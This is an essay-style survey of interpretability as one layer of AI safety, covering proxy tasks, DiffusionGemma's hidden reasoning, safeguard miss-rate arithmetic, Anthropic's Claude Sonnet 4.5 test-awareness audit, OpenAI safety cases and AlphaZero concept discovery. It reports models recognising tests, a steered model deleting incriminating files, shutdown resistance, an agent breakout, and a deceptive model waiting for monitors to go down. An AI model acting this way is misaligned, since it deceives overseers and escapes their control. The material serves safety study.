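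Google DeepMind had already argued that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can use an explanation to predict how a small change to a prompt will affect the model, then test the prediction. They can also search for a hidden goal planted by someone else, as in Anthropic's auditing game. This answers the claim that scores and understanding must conflict, but such tests can still be too easy. The DeepMind team notes that the auditors in that game had a dataset containing a small share of obviously suspicious training documents, so some succeeded with what amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts this approach would work on a real hidden goal.

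The objection is stronger for problems that nobody has thought of. Researchers can only score a proxy task if they know the right answer, so they can test whether a tool finds planted surprises but not whether it finds all the real ones. Jack Lindsey, whose small team at Anthropic does similar work, also uses objective tasks mainly to check a finding at the end, and is wary of letting them guide the research.

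Another commenter doubted that today's models are good proxies for future ones. Researchers can force a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. This works well now, but the commenter expected it to fail on more capable models that could recognise the trick. A model deliberately trained to recognise it might therefore be a better proxy than an ordinary one. Nanda agreed that such models are useful for testing one specific prediction, but preferred to study problems that arise naturally where possible, because they are more realistic.

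*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from one of DeepMind's projects since the change, shows what the approach can produce. It examines a new kind of language model. An ordinary model writes one token at a time, so people can read its reasoning as it goes. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them repeatedly. Between revisions it passes along lists of numbers that people cannot read directly, so much of its reasoning might be hidden.

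The team measured this with opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something people can read. If nobody could read the intermediate states, DiffusionGemma's depth would be up to 608,016, or 28.6 times the corresponding ordinary model's 21,235. The team then restricted the information passed between revisions to the few most likely tokens at each position, and DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. If people can read those tokens, its depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

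Good test scores did not show that the tokens meant anything to a reader, so the researchers also examined them in responses to 800 user prompts. Most of the tokens to which the model gave a reasonably high probability were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The score and the attempt to understand the model therefore supported each other. The researchers used a simple tool from 2020 that translates a model's internal numbers into the words those numbers make most likely.

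Engels and colleagues found that monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from the ordinary model's. They did not fully work out how DiffusionGemma reaches its answers, which is harder because a later word can influence an earlier one. They also warn that the result depends heavily on how Google designed and trained this model. A future model with a different design, or much more training that rewarded only final answers, might pass along information that nobody could translate into words.

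## Interpretability as one fallible layer of safety

Developers who leave part of a model unexplained need other safeguards against whatever may be hidden there. Defence in depth means relying on several imperfect safeguards in the hope that they do not all fail together. Interpretability can be one of these safeguards even if it does not explain everything, but how much it adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the others.

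### Nanda's case against relying on one method

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued for treating interpretability as one fallible layer of safety. He was responding partly to Amodei, who had pointed out that people can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, and hoped that developers who could look inside a model might block all of them systematically. Hubinger and others argue that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour more easily than its thoughts, and some conclude that inspecting a model's internals is the only way to be sure it isn't deceptive. Nanda used to believe this, but he now thinks people who make this argument judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability.

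Researchers have no correct answer to check their explanations against, so they depend on indirect measures of varying quality. Explaining larger models will probably require a lot of work by other AI systems, which may make mistakes. A smart model might learn to arrange its computations so a particular tool cannot read them. Nanda doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complicated property of a complicated system in unpredictable situations. That doubt applies to every method, so better interpretability tools would not remove it. He is less sure what a breakthrough might change, or what large numbers of AI systems doing research might find.

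He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he does not insist on the figure. He wants developers to combine whatever methods give some evidence. They could ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting the copies coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They could also edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have already decided it is not being tested.

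Interpretability can improve such tests. Researchers might examine a model's internals to check whether the model passed a test only because it recognised the test, or to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, which they then confirm in other ways. Probes can also serve as a first check that takes little compute, as they do in Gemini. Nanda thinks a tool is worth having if it catches some of what the tests miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

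Google DeepMind gave interpretability a similar supporting role in the approach to AGI safety it published in April 2025. Its first line of defence against misalignment is training meant to produce an aligned model. The second is monitoring and access limits, which should reduce the harm if that training fails. Interpretability is supposed to make both work better, not to provide a guarantee of its own.

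### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of misaligned models. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's rough standard. But suppose that in one case in 20, a common cause defeats all three at once. The share that gets past every safeguard is then

c + (1 − c)m³,

where c is how often the common cause occurs and m is how often each safeguard misses a model without it. For each safeguard still to miss 10% overall, m has to be about 5.3%. The three together then miss about 5.01%, and the common cause accounts for almost all of it.

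| How often a common cause defeats every safeguard | Missed by three safeguards | Missed by six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| One case in 100 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| One case in 20 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Every safeguard in this table misses 10% of cases when tested alone, so a developer who measured them separately could not tell which row applied. When the safeguards share a common cause of failure, making that cause rarer helps a great deal, while adding three more safeguards hardly helps.

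This is why a weak tool can be more useful than a strong one. Suppose a developer's behavioural tests miss 10% of misaligned models. A second set of tests also misses 10%, but it misses 80% of the models that the first set missed, so together they miss 8%. If the developer instead added an interpretability tool that catches only half of misaligned models, including half of those the first tests miss, the combined miss rate would be 5%.

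Passing the earlier audit, with its 90% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate, reduced the chance of misalignment from 20% to 2.6%. If a model passed three such audits that failed independently, the chance would be about 0.03%. If a common cause made all three audits miss a misaligned model in one case in 20, the chance would be 1.4%, only a modest improvement on a single audit. Extra audits would also hold back more aligned models, about 14% instead of 5% if any alarm stops a release and false alarms are independent.

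Showing that safeguards are independent would take a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, a developer would have to try them on about 3,000 misaligned models, without one getting past all three safeguards, to be 95% confident that they jointly miss no more than 0.1%. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a related objection to deception probes, which is that developers can use a probe without understanding the mechanism it reads, but validating it then takes more work. This seems right if they want to rely on the probe's miss rate. An unvalidated probe could still be useful as an extra alarm, provided nobody weakens another safeguard because of it.

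### Whether internals and behaviour fail for different reasons

A commenter on Nanda's essay gave a good reason to expect interpretability to fail in different cases from methods that rely on what a model says. Companies train models hard to sound like friendly chatbots, so a model may learn to say nice things whatever its goals are. They put much less pressure on its internals, so these may remain a more faithful guide to its goals. The commenter also warned that asking a model about its hidden goals may work better in experiments than on real products, because experimental models have had less of this training.

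Behavioural tests and probes can still fail together. A model that is waiting for a real opportunity may behave well in a test and not be thinking about its plan at the time, so a probe would have nothing to find. Researchers also usually choose a probe's training examples by looking at what models do, so if they don't recognise some kind of behaviour as deception, their tests and their probe may both miss it.

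Independent monitors are less reliable protection against a deceptive model, because it can choose when to act. Suppose three monitors each stop working for one hour in ten, at unrelated times. All three are down together for about one hour in 1,000, so a fault that appears at a random hour has a 0.1% chance of getting past them. A model that can tell when they are down needs to wait only about 1,000 hours on average, or six weeks, even though the monitors still fail independently.

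One critic of relying on written reasoning expected that future models might think in a form people cannot read. Restrictions on what a model can do, such as sandboxes, fail for more clearly different reasons, since they do not depend on knowing what the model wants. Another commenter said that research on AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from causing serious harm, relies mostly on such restrictions. But they fail if a model turns out to be more capable than its developers thought, as when OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026.

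### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

In September 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to check whether its behavioural tests of the model could be trusted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from recognising tests.

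Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether recognizing a test also affected the model when it did not mention the test. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. In scenarios like these, the feature whose activity grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. They measured this activity only while the model was reading the prompt, so the growth could not simply reflect what the model later wrote about being tested.

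They then tried to suppress the recognition by steering. They chose ten features that seemed related to it, along with four steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real". Steering the model away from each of these 14 directions in turn, at every token, made it mention tests much less often. Most directions made it misbehave in 1 to 5% of scenarios or not at all, and the highest rates were 8 to 9%. When the researchers did the same with ten randomly chosen features, the model mentioned tests somewhat less often and never misbehaved. So disturbing the network probably wasn't enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour.

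In one scenario, the model learned from company emails that it had been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to reveal this, but a maintenance period would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Normally, the model refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, because the steered model gave no reasons for the deletion, and models that misbehave in such scenarios without steering usually give some.

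The effect of steering varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was in a test, and steering raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent. In a test about financial crimes, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and steering never made it misbehave. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, steering made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start to pursue goals of its own. In one conversation, it trained another model on real users' data marked "Do Not Use", while admitting that this broke the rules.

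The figure of 8 to 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably somewhat too high even for the direction that produced it. Eight cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%. The figure also doesn't estimate how often people would see the released model misbehave, because the researchers had altered the model and the scenarios were designed to provoke misbehavior. It isn't an upper limit either, since a better choice of directions might have revealed more. The scenarios closely resembled ones used in the model's training, which may have made it behave unusually well in them. Even at its highest rate, the steered model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

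Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. It found no evidence of strategic deception and suspected that recognising a test simply makes the model focus more on its ethical principles, but said its experiments were far from airtight and could not rule deception out. A commenter on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* was similarly cautious about the argument that the model must have behaved well in some situations it could not distinguish from real use. A scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour in most such situations is weak evidence that it isn't scheming.

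The researchers examined a tiny part of the network. Their autoencoder covered one layer, they steered with 14 directions, and they could not be certain that those directions represented only the model's recognition that it was being tested. Even so, the audit showed that a perfect score overstated how well the model would behave. Nanda had hoped a few months earlier that imperfect tools could help correct imperfect tests, and the audit is a good example of this.

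### Safety cases before training

Companies have continued to examine models' internals alongside their behaviour. Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness again in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals and tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card.

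Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors models with classifiers that read their activations at every token they produce. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

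In such a system, the investigators can only catch what the classifiers pass on. If the classifiers missed 10% of dangerous cases and the investigators wrongly dismissed 10% of the rest, the system would miss 19%, whereas two independent safeguards with the same error rates would miss 1%. The classifiers therefore have to catch nearly everything, even if they raise many false alarms. The investigators also rely on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI reported in September 2026 had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. Reading activations could partly make up for this, but only if the classifiers keep working on cases that people can no longer confirm from the reasoning.

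On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those in other industries, covering how developers train the model to be aligned, contain it and monitor it.

Some of the guidelines would help keep these layers independent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, developers could in effect be training the model against the monitor that reads the same text. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block further progress. Records of agents' actions should be impossible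 to alter, so that a model that gets past one safeguard cannot also hide the evidence from investigators.

The process for reviewing a safety case is meant to expose weak arguments. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains that another member of the team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond, and then senior leaders review the case, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the claims, and a new problem that undermines the case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. The dissenting report seems particularly useful for finding causes of failure that several safeguards share, which someone responsible for only one safeguard could easily overlook.

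So developers are expected to show in advance that it is safe to proceed, as in the early arguments for proof, but the guidelines don't require them to understand the network fully. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, although by November the company was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

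In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes those reviews, OpenAI explains that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once the model has broader access. This makes sense, but it means that a model never faces every safeguard at full strength, so multiplying all the safeguards' miss rates together would underestimate the combined miss rate at any particular stage.

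### Layers and a failure nobody can correct

Most of these safeguards reduce the chance that a misaligned model gets an opportunity to do serious harm. Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that the safeguards together miss 5% of misaligned models. The chance that the model is misaligned and gets past them all is 1%. If ten generations of models each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such failure would be almost 10%. If the safeguards missed only 0.1% of misaligned models, the chance over ten generations would be about 0.2%. That difference matters greatly if a failure would be final, but neither set of safeguards makes recovery possible.

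Strong containment can delay the critical try, as Carlsmith hoped other defences would. If an AI could not take over while its safeguards were in place, it would not have a decisive strategic advantage, and people could learn from a failed escape attempt. Containment might also give developers time to get useful safety research from models they do not trust.

Once an AI has that advantage, however, containment no longer protects people, and they have to rely on earlier evidence from tests, training and internals that its motives are good. Its greater capability could plausibly undermine all of this evidence at once, because it could help the AI recognise tests, write harmless-looking reasoning and perhaps make its internals harder to read. Developers cannot measure how often this would happen by testing weaker models that lack these abilities.

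Layers of safety therefore reduce the risk of a critical try without removing the worry behind it. That may be enough for someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely to begin with, or that people can delay such a try until they have much better evidence. It would not be enough for someone who wants the 99.9% reliability that Nanda mentions for a superintelligence. Nanda does not expect that level of reliability, and thinks interpretability may be most useful earlier, with systems powerful enough to be dangerous but still easier to test and contain.

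## Reasons for full understanding that do not need a single try

If people could survive, notice and correct every mistake an AI system made, developers would not need to understand a model fully to avoid a final catastrophe, and waiting until they did would have drawbacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, discusses a "complete understanding" trap, in which waiting delays both useful applications and the experience of real use that safety research could learn from. Barez, Wu and colleagues would generally let developers deploy a model once it met well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes fields. But researchers have other reasons for wanting to understand networks, and most of these would still apply even if every mistake could be corrected.

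### Finding the cause of a fault

Gao's first reason in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is debugging. Programmers often look for a fault by printing a few values as the program runs. Each value tells them a little, and the picture they build up can be misleading. With a debugger, they can pause the program and inspect it, and they may notice at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way when it is hard to tell from behaviour which explanation is right, for example when a model might be scheming.

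Full understanding would be useful even if people could correct every fault, because they usually have to find the cause first. Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs and developers think a fix halves that rate. Judging by behaviour alone, they would need about 4,700 runs with the fix and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If they knew which mechanism caused the failures, they could check directly whether the fix had disabled it.

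The comparison with a debugger is slightly too favourable. Researchers can already read every activation in a network, just as a debugger shows every variable, but nobody has labelled the activations. To correct a fault, they need to understand only the part of the network involved and whatever feeds into it, unless they want to show that the fault has no second cause. If every failure is correctable, they can wait for any second cause to appear.

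Researchers may also find the cause with simpler tools, as when Google DeepMind's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that changing a model's prompt often controls its behaviour better than changing its internals. They also cite a test in which AI agents that investigate other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations.

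A commenter on Gao's essay replied that simpler methods are more limited in what they can achieve. Many of them find a warning signal and then change the model to reduce it, which favours faults that don't set it off. With a deeper understanding, developers might remove the cause instead. Having many tries doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since each correction selects again for faults that the signal misses. The commenter thought it plausible that ambitious research could succeed in time, but nobody has yet shown on a frontier model that deeper understanding has this advantage.

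### Knowing when a method will stop working

Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by switching settings until the problem goes away. Someone who does this doesn't know when the problem will return. The failure may also go unnoticed because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a steering vector that stops working doesn't produce an error message.

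Olah gives an example from physics. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and it works well until the gas condenses. It predicts that steam at ordinary pressure will shrink by about 10% as it cools from 127°C to 87°C, but the steam turns to water at 100°C and shrinks more than a thousandfold. Someone who knew only the law would not expect this from measurements above 100°C. Olah thinks that predicting such exceptions is one of the best signs that a more detailed theory is working.

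To explain why gases condense, physicists had to know that molecules attract one another, but not where each molecule was. Similarly, researchers might predict when a safety method will fail if they understand the mechanism it relies on well enough, even if they can't explain the rest of the model. OpenAI's sparse-circuit team did this on a small scale when it predicted that its model would misjudge long lists.

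The account also has to be right, which is hard to establish even for simple tasks. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained to perform group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third, such as two shuffles of a deck into one. In 2023 a team proposed an explanation of how these networks worked. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Each explanation improved on the last, but a developer who relied on the first might have been wrong about when the network would fail.

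If every failure is correctable, a warning that a method will fail saves money and prevents harm, and developers can weigh its value against the consequences of waiting for the failure. If a later system allows only one try, they need the warning before that try. Gao's second reason then becomes much stronger, because it addresses the worry that success with weaker systems is too little evidence about stronger ones. It still requires an explanation only of the parts of a model that could make the method fail, though in a model that might be deceptive, almost any part could do so.

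### Deliberate design and faster progress

Olah hoped that researchers could design models deliberately, partly so that they would notice what they didn't understand. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives his example of somebody who has only ever seen people build bridges by piling up wood, and who might not realise that building a bigger one is anything to worry about. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had analysed one. Olah thought that if it became normal to understand even part of a model, the parts that nobody understood might start to look alarming.

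Deliberate design is still a reason to understand models when mistakes can be corrected, but trial and error is then a stronger alternative. Trial and error works well when failures do little harm, and it has produced most of the progress in machine learning so far. Deliberate design becomes more attractive as each attempt gets more expensive. Designers would need to know a lot about why particular parts of a model work and how training produces them, but they could leave many details unexplained, as bridge builders do.

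Better understanding could also help companies build more capable AI sooner. Olah agreed that it probably would, but was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater. He thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps the best. If deliberate design wins, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also start to build models they understand, which he expected to help considerably with alignment. If it doesn't, interpretability won't bring this benefit, but it won't speed up progress in this way either.

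That is a reasonable answer for design, but elsewhere the harm can come without the benefit. A company could use a better debugger to find out why its model is bad at maths and never use it to look for deception. How much harm faster progress does also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Suppose that each year of preparation before the first system able to take over would reduce the risk of failure by two percentage points. Interpretability research that brought this system forward by a year would have to reduce the risk by more than two points to be worthwhile. Somebody who believes in one critical try therefore has the strongest reason both to want understanding and to worry about what else it might speed up.

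### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Olah's idea of "microscope AI" was to learn from what a model knows without letting it act. He said he found this idea beautiful in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. There is now a small example of people learning from a network's internals this way.

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

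They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The team recorded the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and along worse ones that it had considered, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, such that

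v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Such a direction might represent something that AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. For something it was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version, trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, and tested it on new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

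Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

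In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lessons and two of four afterwards.

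Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the lessons may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The early version of AlphaZero learned more when trained on positions chosen for a concept than on random ones. The team did not make this comparison with people, so it is unclear how much the grandmasters gained from the concepts and how much from seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions.

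This reason for understanding a model doesn't depend on danger, and people can benefit from a very incomplete understanding. The team found only some of AlphaZero's concepts and had trouble putting even those into words. Microscope AI would require a far more complete understanding if people used it instead of an AI that acts, because they would have to extract nearly everything they wanted from the model themselves.

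### Curiosity

Olah also wants to understand networks because he finds them interesting. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines an alien organism landing on Earth that could do what neural networks do. He says biologists would fight for the right to study it, and he thinks people should be just as curious about networks. He describes an image network with a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people, such as one that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

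Olah says that even if AI were safe, it would be kind of sad if people lived happily in a world they no longer understood. He would prefer a future in which they could still reason about what was going on. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify holding back a model until the research is complete. Research done out of curiosity has no deadline and doesn't have to explain everything. Biologists learned a great deal about cells long before they could account for every molecule.

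### Whether a model can be harmed

People may also want to know whether an AI system has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. This is hard to settle from what a model says, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. A model could describe distress convincingly whether or not it felt any. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that models' explanations of themselves may repeat how people usually explain their reasoning, and may change when the same question is reworded.

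Looking inside a model could help researchers check what it says about itself. If a model claims that a certain feature affected its answer, researchers can remove that feature and see whether the answer changes. They could similarly check whether a report of distress comes from a lasting internal state that also affects the model's other behaviour, or only from the wording of the question. Researchers have had some success in training models to report hidden objectives accurately. That is easier than training them to report distress accurately, because researchers know which objective they planted but have no known right answer about distress to check the training against.

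Partial understanding of a model might be enough to dismiss a particular report that it feels something. But even two people who agreed about every circuit in the model could disagree about whether it felt anything, because they would also need a theory of which processes matter for feeling.

The possibility that models can suffer is a reason to understand them fully even when mistakes are correctable, because people have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. If a company wrongly assumed that its models could not suffer, no crash or customer complaint would reveal the mistake. It would not threaten humanity, but it might continue for as long as the company ran the models.

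### Letting AI systems do the work

All these reasons would justify more research if it cost less, and AI systems are starting to do some of it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts to test them, and revises them based on the results. Another agent writes sets of prompts, compares the activations they produce, and searches for features worth explaining. On Google's Gemma 2 models and on sparse networks, the system produced better explanations than asking a language model once for a label.

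Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts could check a random sample of automated explanations, for example 5%. For the 12 million features in use in Claude's largest dictionary, this would cut one person's reading from a century to about five years, or a month for a team of 60. If the experts found no errors among those 600,000 explanations, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 60 of the 12 million were wrong.

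That assumes the experts would recognise an error. An automated explanation can look rigorous but be incomplete, and Barez and colleagues note that an AI system may repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines. If developers then use its findings to improve the next model, and that model does the next round of interpretability research, the mistake may become harder to find. Olah's compromise was to let AI speed up the research while people verified the important parts, which requires people to know which parts are important.

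Cheaper research also doesn't strengthen the case for full understanding over simpler methods, because AI agents can run behavioural tests too. If a thousand agents could question a model in every way anyone had thought of, a complete explanation might add less. An AI system that understood a model and repaired its faults would meet the need for debugging, but unless it could also teach, people would learn nothing from it, whereas the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero.
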